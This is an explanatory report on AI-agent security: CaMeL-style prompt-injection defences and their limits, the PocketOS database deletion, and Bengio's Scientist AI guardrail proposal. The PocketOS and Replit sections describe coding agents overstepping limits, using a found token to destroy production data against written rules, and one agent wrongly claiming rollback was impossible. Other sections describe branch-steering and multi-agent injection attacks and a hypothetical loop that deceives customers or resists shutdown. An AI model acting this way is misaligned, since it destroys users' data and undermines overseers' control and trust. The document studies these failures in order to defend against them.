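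These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. *AgentSys* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that may write poor programs. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL through an adapter and compared it with its own system. Garby and colleagues also presented a competing design.

CaMeL's attack rate is low partly because some runs end before the agent finishes the user's task. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls, usually looking something up and then stopping before it did what the user wanted. These runs count as secure, but if an agent stops before sending an email, the run doesn't show whether it can send one safely. Agents might finish more of these tasks with stronger models or better prompts, and the attack rate should then be measured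 again.

In Garby's tests, the policies prevented the few attacks that had succeeded without them, but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Many ordinary requests, such as paying the amount shown on a bill, require an agent to act on untrusted data. Somebody must write a policy for each kind of action, keep it up to date and decide which exceptions to allow.

CaMeL also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

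### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A program written in advance can use new information only in ways that its author anticipated. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever the organiser's email says", the privileged model can't predict which tools it will need. It can refuse, or it can write a program in which the email's contents determine which tools are called. A ReAct agent could follow the email, which is more useful but less safe.

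*AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks where they have to change their plans in response to what they find, and where the data they read contains at least one helpful instruction. CaMeL's privileged model can't read that instruction, because CaMeL withholds helpful instructions in the data along with harmful ones.

Operating a computer through its screen seems even less suited to a fixed program, since an agent can't know in advance which windows or notices will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work by having the privileged model write a branch for every situation it could foresee. As the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and each answer determines which branch runs. A typical AgentDojo program had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while the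 new programs averaged 41 calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen for 109 of these tasks, apparently the ones it had solved without the defence. The system completed 28% of them on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The higher figure is achievable in practice only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm.

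Fides, a related system, replans by writing one step at a time, but its planner still can't see the untrusted results of earlier steps. On 60 tasks, Fides completed 33% at the first attempt, compared with 42% for the adapted CaMeL, and with five attempts the two were almost level. Fides added 29.6 times the undefended agent's total token use, while CaMeL added 1.88 times that total. Replanning apparently helps little when the planner can't see what has changed.

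### Choosing among approved branches

Branches let an attacker influence which steps a program runs. A program that branches on ten yes-or-no answers in sequence has up to 2^10 = 1,024 possible paths, and an attacker who controls all the answers can choose any of them. CaMeL guarantees only that the privileged model wrote every path, not that the program takes the right one.

Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, the quarantined model mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice, so the agent's planned click on the notice took it to the attacker's website. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and using a second model to check the first one's answer was also unreliable.

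Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with a new benchmark in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of tests against a ReAct agent and in 89.5% against a plain dual-LLM agent, so separating the models hardly helped. Even attacks that tried to introduce an action outside the plan worked in 89% of tests against the dual-LLM agent, presumably because the effect of a planned click depends on what is under the pointer.

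Their defence, COBRA, limits which websites, operations and values each branch may use, and sets these limits before the agent sees any outside content. Programs between the agent and the network then check each outgoing request. COBRA blocked every attack in the benchmark and completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the plain dual-LLM agent. But blocking every attack is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks the same limits that COBRA is designed to enforce.

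Tests on other teams' benchmarks show the limits of COBRA's protection. When COBRA had only a list of the websites the agent could visit, 14 of 19 attacks in one benchmark succeeded because the harmful operations were on approved sites. With a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post, which COBRA can't check. It also can't enforce a spending limit if the price appears on the screen but not in the request that places the order.

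Whether COBRA raises or lowers task completion depends on what it is compared with. With COBRA, GPT-5 planned for a small screen-reading model, and together they completed 36.8% of 361 computer tasks. The small model alone completed 23.5%, but this compares two models with one. When Claude Sonnet 5 did both jobs, it completed 38.8% with COBRA and 51.0% as an ordinary ReAct agent. All these systems had up to five attempts per task.

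### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction.

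The first two agents to handle the text treated it as untrusted data, and their programs did not change. The text lost its untrusted tag when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a line to its program. The agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

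The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags on the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies. A policy might have stopped the extra email, but one that relied on tags would have had little information to use, because the messaging agent had received the text as a trusted instruction.

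### Tracking data without a separate planner

The protection may not require two models. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a single ReAct loop. The agent reads outside text and writes code, but a type checker checks the code before it runs and rejects any that would send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's preferred hotel, which the policy allowed.

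TACIT can change its plan after reading something, which CaMeL can't, but it depends entirely on its checks. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's fixed program stops about two-thirds of the banking attacks without relying on any policy, whereas in TACIT an injected instruction can influence the code itself. A missing rule is therefore likely to do more harm in TACIT.

Garby and colleagues tried a compromise in their own agent, Randori. Before the agent reads any outside data, its planner can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a particular action. With one model, this raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 54% to 65%. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed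 the user's instruction and made the payment the attacker requested. A rule against basing payments on files would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from paying a genuine bill.

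## PocketOS: a coding agent that deleted a production database

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

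### Nine seconds

Crane gives this sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers get them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
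4. It sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, which customers were using, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. The newest backup he could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

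Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command, the token found on the user's machine and the immediate deletion. Cursor and Anthropic seem to have said nothing in the first days, and Tom's Hardware found no statement from either for its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### Conflicting reports

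Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had asked the agent to optimise its infrastructure, and that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". This account looks wrong, because Crane's post contains no such instruction and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. However, neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says what the staging task was.

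Reports also differ on how much data survived. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps. Both match Crane's first post, but on Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. ABC News' Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. The recent data was therefore recovered, but the main evidence that all of it was recovered is Railway's own statement.

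The 30 minutes also leave out most of the outage, since PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday.

### Why a written rule does not limit authority

PocketOS had given the agent a written rule never to guess. Another rule, as the agent later quoted it, was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so this rule didn't literally cover what the agent did. It could protect the database only if the agent extended it to databases, as a sensible reader would. The rule against guessing doesn't help when an agent mistakes a guess for a fact.

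Better wording in the rules file might have helped, but it wouldn't have changed what the agent's token allowed it to do. The model reads the rules as text, which makes some outputs less likely. Railway's servers never receive that text. They check whether the token is valid and what it permits, so the same command with the same token works whatever the rules file contains. For much the same reason, a model's written refusal doesn't stop its tool calls.

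Critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Crane hadn't intended to give the agent that access, but a component's authority depends on what it can reach, and the agent gained a powerful token's permissions once it could read the file containing it.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with fewer permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within a project, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

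Even the narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because those limits only restrict where a token works. The token was for managing domains, presumably for the live service, so it would have needed access to the production environment. Least privilege therefore also required limiting it to domain operations, since otherwise it could still have deleted the production volume. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the login system for third-party apps has permissions he describes as granular.

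### Replit and Kiro

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change the database, and removing its access to make changes would have prevented the deletion.

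The third case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one service in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro had reportedly chosen to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. Access settings limit what an agent can do, and the agent chooses among the actions they allow. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but wouldn't necessarily have been as likely to. Amazon's reply does identify the part that is easier to fix, because a company can correct a permission in minutes but not a model's judgement.

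### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. The answer made the story famous, and Crane presents it as an admission on the record.

A language model produces such an answer the way it produces any other text. Its input presumably included the rules, the command and a question from an angry user, and an apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation. Some of the answer can be checked, since the command shows that the agent deleted a volume and the rules file shows what PocketOS had told it. But the claim that the agent *believed* the deletion would be limited to staging describes a past state of the model, and the model has no reliable record of that state. The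 claim is plausible, but the confession adds little evidence for it.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* makes a similar point about explanations and recommends relying on logs. It is based on a later interview in which Crane showed his rules file and session log. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in blaming missing controls, but its point about explanations holds regardless. Logs establish the order of events and may contain reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. That reasoning is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, but it may not be what produced the action. A stronger test would be to restore the situation just before the deletion and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If labelling the volume "production" made the deletions stop, confusion about the environment would be a good explanation.

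The Replit agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he then found that he could.

### Could better judgement have been enough?

The agent could have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked Crane what to do, or looked up which environment used the volume before deleting it. Either step would probably have saved the data, and a more careful model would take such steps more often. Crane stresses that he was already paying for what he considered the best model on the market.

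Programmers on the forum Hacker News argued about how far anyone can rely on a language model to avoid destructive mistakes. One wrote that a model can produce any sequence of text, so a failure that no engineering control prevents will eventually happen. Another objected that physics also allows a ceiling to disintegrate at any moment, and nobody plans for it. A possible failure may be too rare to matter, depending on the failure rate multiplied by the number of actions. If an agent makes one destructive mistake in 100,000 actions, and a company's agents take 500 actions a day, the company should expect one such mistake every 200 days. At one in a billion, the expected wait is thousands of years. Nobody has published a rate for the kind of mistake that PocketOS suffered, so a company can't assume the rate is that low.

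### Confirmation, delay and separate backups

Crane's complaint that Railway never asked for confirmation drew scorn on Hacker News, because software calls an API and no one is there to type "DELETE". Several people argued that the agent would have answered yes if the API had replied "Are you sure?", and would have made both calls if the deletion had required two.

This is probably right about a confirmation step that only asks a question, but a confirmation step can also supply information. One programmer described APIs he had built in which the first request only returns a list of what the deletion would affect and a one-time code that approves just that change. An agent that received "production database, in use" might have stopped, although nobody has tested this. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email to a person. That works as long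 as the agent can't read the person's messages.

A delay would have been more dependable. Users already had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. According to Cooper, the agent's command used a legacy endpoint that lacked the delay. An earlier technical post by Abdelwahab shows how such a gap can arise. It describes a function that deleted a volume immediately if a delay setting was off or if the request lacked certain details, such as which user had made it.

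Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API command, and a Railway employee explained on the company's support forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after Crane's post spread. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the window would have limited the damage to a short interruption instead of a weekend of lost bookings.

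It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. But in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), an exchange from about March 2026, a Railway employee had told a customer that the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. Support staff may not have known about the disaster backups, or may not have offered them, but either way a customer couldn't have planned on them.

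Keeping a copy with a different company removes that uncertainty, and companies needed such copies before AI agents existed. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund in 2024. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup elsewhere. The newsletter republished the story in May 2026, when Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took the provider offline. If PocketOS had kept a separate copy that the agent had no token for, it would have lost only the data added since the last copy, though the agent could still have deleted the volume.

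### What a person can approve

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, but the user can judge only what the prompt displays. For the PocketOS deletion, it would have displayed a web address, a token, the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning with 3d2c42fb. Nothing in that text distinguishes production from staging, so a developer who knew that the agent was working in staging could reasonably have assumed the volume held test data and approved the command. A useful prompt would have included facts that only Railway had, such as which service was using the volume and what would happen to its backups.

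Prompts also become less effective as they become more frequent, because users get used to approving them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and approving them is correct.

Suppose an agent requests approval 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once in 50 working days. Reading every request for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, so most people will start to skim. Uber's safety driver became complacent in the same way, though the agent at least waits for an answer. If the agent instead requests approval only for deletions and similar actions, which make up 2% of its requests, the user gets two prompts a day. One in 100 of those prompts is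 dangerous, and reading both takes a minute a day.

The hard part is picking out that 2%. A program on the developer's computer has to work out from the text of a general-purpose web request command that this particular request destroys data. Railway, the provider, is in a better position to decide which actions need a person because it knows exactly what `volumeDelete` does.

Railway's dashboard can also batch changes and show the user their effects before applying them, so a person reviews one list instead of answering dozens of interruptions. Destructive changes proposed by Railway's own agent go through the same review, but it would not have applied to Cursor's agent, which bypassed the dashboard. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a more restricted connection for outside agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using this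 connection cannot go rogue, but it protects a database only if the agent has no other way in, such as a forgotten token in a file.

### What each safeguard costs in speed

Least privilege takes work before the agent starts and causes interruptions afterwards. In *pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete*, a developer says he had copied one file containing every key into each agent's workspace. After reading about PocketOS, he gave each agent its own credential. His clean-up agent can now change only three housekeeping tables, and the log soon showed that the database had refused its attempt to go beyond them.

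Some refusals will block legitimate work. If an agent makes 200 calls a day, 2% of them are necessary but forbidden, and each takes a person ten minutes to sort out, people spend 40 minutes a day on them, and the agent also spends time waiting. Developers who find this annoying tend to issue a broader token, so the agent accumulates more authority than it needs. The permissions of an agent that restructures the production database are also hard to reduce, because the job requires the power to destroy data.

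Reversible deletion hardly slows the agent, because the command returns at once while the provider keeps the data for two more days. A company that deletes 50 gigabytes a day would have about 100 gigabytes awaiting permanent deletion at any time, which costs little to store. Requiring a person for every destructive action, as Crane proposed on Hacker News, is much slower. Another user replied that this requirement would make automatic clean-up impossible, and suggested delays and finer permissions instead.

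The delay has other drawbacks. Somebody has to notice the mistake before the window closes, and a deletion on a Friday evening could become permanent before anyone returns to work on Monday. A person who asks a company to erase their data may also object if the provider only hides it for a while. The protection covers only the actions that its designers made reversible. After the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer accidentally deleted a database's contents with a command run inside the database, and asked for the same rescue. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different. Railway had safeguards for a deleted volume, but here the volume was still in place and the data inside it was gone.

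## Scientist AI: a proposal to keep the predicting model from acting

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A system that estimated how likely that guess was to be wrong, and blocked the command if the risk was too high, might have saved the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model that could do this, called *Scientist AI*. It would explain and predict events but have no goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it.

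The proposal responds to a worry that training capable agents to imitate people and earn rewards will give them unintended goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Scientist AI would help researchers generate and test hypotheses. It would also act as a *guardrail* for other AI systems, meaning a runtime monitor that bases its decisions on the estimated probability of harm.

### A model that predicts without preferring

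Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to it) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. A neural network called the inference machine receives a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between queries.

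Scientist AI's training data would also differ from a language model's. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI's data would record that somebody made the claim, and the model would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

Averaging over theories matters when an action is harmless under the most likely theory but harmful under another. Suppose the evidence gives a 95% probability that a storage volume holds test data and a 5% probability that it holds customers' data. A model that uses only the most likely theory predicts no harm from deleting the volume, while one that averages over both predicts a 5% risk of harm.

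### Keeping goals out of training

A predictor can influence the world through its answers. For example, a bank's customers may stay calm if they read a forecast that 5% of them will withdraw their money, and panic if the forecast is 90%, so either forecast could come true. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to favour whichever forecast makes the world easier to predict.

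*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Training may only bring its answers closer to the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. If there are several forecasts that would each come true if it were published, ordinary software outside the predictor, called the *scaffold*, chooses among them by written criteria.

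The 2026 paper also contains a safety theorem. It defines a predictor as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The researchers group randomly initialised predictors by training error and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, because nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. The proof takes a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small.

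The argument for R being small is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm occurs only if the guardrail approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

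The tiny number in the illustration depends on errors being independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't make. If one predictor in 1,000 has learned that gradual manipulation is harmless, that misconception could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least one in 1,000. Neural networks apply what they learn to many cases, so one misconception could plausibly cause many errors. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the hazard.

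### The threshold rule

In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them. It blocks the action if

P(harm | action, context) > limit

People choose the limit. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and an agent proposes to delete the volume that has a 5% chance of holding customers' data. The risk is 500 times the limit, so the guardrail blocks the command. The agent could then look up which environment uses the volume. If the answer lowered the estimated risk to 1 in 100,000, the guardrail would allow the deletion.

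This works only if the guardrail has evidence that the volume may not be a test copy. If it made the agent's mistake and rated the volume as almost certainly a test copy, it would approve the deletion.

The 2026 version applies the rule to the predictor's own answers and compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

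The formal rule measures the increase in risk in *log-odds*:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3. Raising it from 10% to 11% increases them by only 0.11, although it adds about 1,100 times as much probability. A limit of 1 on the increase in log-odds would block the first increase in risk and allow the second, so designers would also need to limit the added probability itself.

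The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Uber's car held off braking for a second while a pedestrian was in its path, and a guardrail that blocked a brake command could do the same. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis and that an agent needs a safe default action.

### Limits for 100,000 actions

A limit that looks strict for one action can be loose for a busy system. If a system takes 100,000 actions a year and each carries a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harms is

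100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year

This is the most harm the limit allows if the estimates are right, and most actions would presumably be far safer than the limit requires. But a company that can accept only one harm in 100 years would need an average risk of 1 in 10 million per action. That is hard to verify, because even a system with that level of risk would cause only about one harm every 100 years on average.

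A single strict limit on the risk of each action would also block useful work. A *risk budget* instead limits the total risk across actions. With a budget of 0.01 expected harms a year, 99,000 routine actions, each with a one in 100 million chance of harm, would use about 0.001. That would leave room for 900 riskier actions, each with a one in 100,000 chance. Because the predictor has no memory, other software would have to keep the running total.

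*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets limits from the top down in a hypothetical safety case. The total probability allowed for harms without human malice is 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its operators.

Adding up risks works only if the estimates account for how actions combine, because ten steps that are each harmless alone may be dangerous together. The guardrail can receive a history of earlier answers as context, but Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole deployment. They leave the method for connecting the two limits to future work.

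### Correlated errors

Correlation between harms doesn't change the expected number of harms, but it changes what a company would observe. If the 100,000 actions at the limit were independent, a year without any harm would occur about once in 22,000 years. At the opposite extreme, a shared fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every action harmful, and otherwise none is. The expected number is still 10 a year, but almost every year passes without harm, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

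Errors in the estimates do change the expected number of harms. Suppose the guardrail estimates the risk of one kind of deletion at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. If 1,000 of the year's actions are of this kind, the expected number of harms from them alone is 10. An agent that tries different actions until one passes will also tend to find cases where the guardrail is wrong.

A second guardrail helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two independent guardrails that each miss 1 in 100 harmful actions would together miss 1 in 10,000, but two copies of one model may still miss nearly 1 in 100. This weakens the 2025 suggestion to guard one Scientist AI with another instance of itself.

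*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, software can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so any software guardrail enforcing them will make some errors. The proof doesn't establish how often guardrails fail in practice, and a rule based on probabilities isn't meant to be perfect.

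Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so that the system can't easily get around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a trustworthy model is that capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted one. This objection is strong for a developer who is free to choose between the two, but weaker where companies have already deployed agents. Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail partly because they expect companies to build agents despite the risks.

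### A predictor inside a loop

A predictor can become part of an agent even if it has no goals of its own. Suppose a shop's software asks a predictor how likely each of three actions is to raise sales by 10% this month:

| Action | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Better product photographs | 20% |
| A discount | 35% |
| A false warning that stock is running out | 60% |

The software carries out the action with the highest number, includes the result in its next query and repeats the process. The predictor only reports probabilities and the software only picks the largest one, but together they pursue sales, adapt to what happens and deceive customers. The predictor's honesty makes the system more effective because its estimate for the false warning is accurate.

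The same loop could resist being switched off. If a plan that disables the off switch is more likely to reach the sales target, an accurate predictor gives it a higher probability.

Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025. They replied that a guardrail should block dangerous questions and answers, that security measures should control access to the model, and that laws and treaties are needed because technical measures aren't enough. The 2026 paper states that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. The system's designers put any agency in the scaffold, where people can read and audit the code.

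This claim is narrower than saying the system has no goals, but it is still useful. An auditor can find the line of code that selects the action most likely to raise sales, which is much harder when a goal is hidden in a neural network. But nothing in that line refers to false warnings, which the loop finds by searching. The 2025 paper acknowledges that choosing plans with a high probability of success might imitate reward maximisation and bring back its risks.

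### Who controls the loop

If a careful developer runs the predictor, the loop and the guardrail on its own servers, the guardrail can check every action before it takes effect. It could block the false warning about stock, and the shop would get the discount.

An outside user who can only query the predictor can still run the loop on another computer. The developer's guardrail can check the questions and answers but not the actions. The user can split a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions, or spread the questions over several accounts. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can remove the guardrail. A company that runs its own loop may raise the limit when blocked actions cost it money, much as developers who tire of refusals issue broader tokens.

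The reply therefore depends heavily on who controls the loop. If the training works as intended, the predictor has no hidden goals, no matter who uses it. But the whole system is safe only if the person in control chooses acceptable goals and keeps the guardrail in place.

The loop can produce a harmful plan even if its operator means well, because it also searches for plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. If it considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The operator can reduce this risk by having the loop consider fewer plans, but the system will then be worse at reaching its goal.

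### Tools and agents

Researchers had argued for years about whether useful AI has to act. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, may need broad knowledge of the world without needing plans to change it. Some services could develop new ones, so people could have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals.

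Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that AI systems limited to advising people will lose out to systems that act. One reason is that waiting for a person's approval is slow, so a trading program that has to wait will miss opportunities that a faster program takes. The other is that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations can learn more than one that passively receives examples.

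Drexler is right that knowledge doesn't require goals and that bounded tasks limit damage. CaMeL's quarantined model is an example of a bounded service. But such services lose their bounds if somebody connects them, as happened at PocketOS.

Branwen's argument about competition fits what has happened since, as companies have connected language models to tools, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. If an enforceable law required a guardrail on every agent, no company would gain an advantage by leaving it out.

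He is right that Scientist AI has a drawback in how it learns. Under the 2026 rules, the predictor can't learn from the effects of its answers during the current training run, though developers may record those effects in a larger dataset and train a later version on it. An agent, by contrast, can try something and learn from the result at once. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by proposing a system that suggests the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would run the experiments, so the system would learn only as fast as a laboratory can produce results.

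Part of the disagreement is about what counts as acting. Branwen counts internal choices, such as what to compute next, as actions. Scientist AI would make such choices when it selects which explanations to consider, but only to make its answers more accurate. The benefits of these choices therefore don't show that a model needs goals in the world.

### What existed by late 2026

By late 2026 Scientist AI was mainly a design with a mathematical argument behind it:

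| Part | Intended property | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Separates facts from claims | A list of requirements, but no complete algorithm |
| Predictor | Gives the probabilities that the data support | A mathematical framework. By 2025, researchers had tried related methods on small, specialised problems |
| Training process | Never rewards the effects of answers | A formal definition that is hard to check from a model's behaviour |
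| Guardrail | Withholds answers that are too risky | A formal rule and worked examples |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Treats planted instructions as something somebody wrote | An argument for partial protection, with testing left to future work |

LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal signals during one sentence, and the models could often identify which sentence was affected. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test a Scientist AI.

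In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero, which said they would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million from the two governments will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) described the system as still being built.

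The first product may be quite different from the full design. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. The 2025 plan was to build the short-term version by further training an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. Such a guardrail could be useful, and developers could test it on real agents much sooner than the full design. But it would start from a model trained to imitate people. The 2026 safety argument wouldn't apply to it, because that argument assumes the predictor learned from specially prepared data without such imitation.
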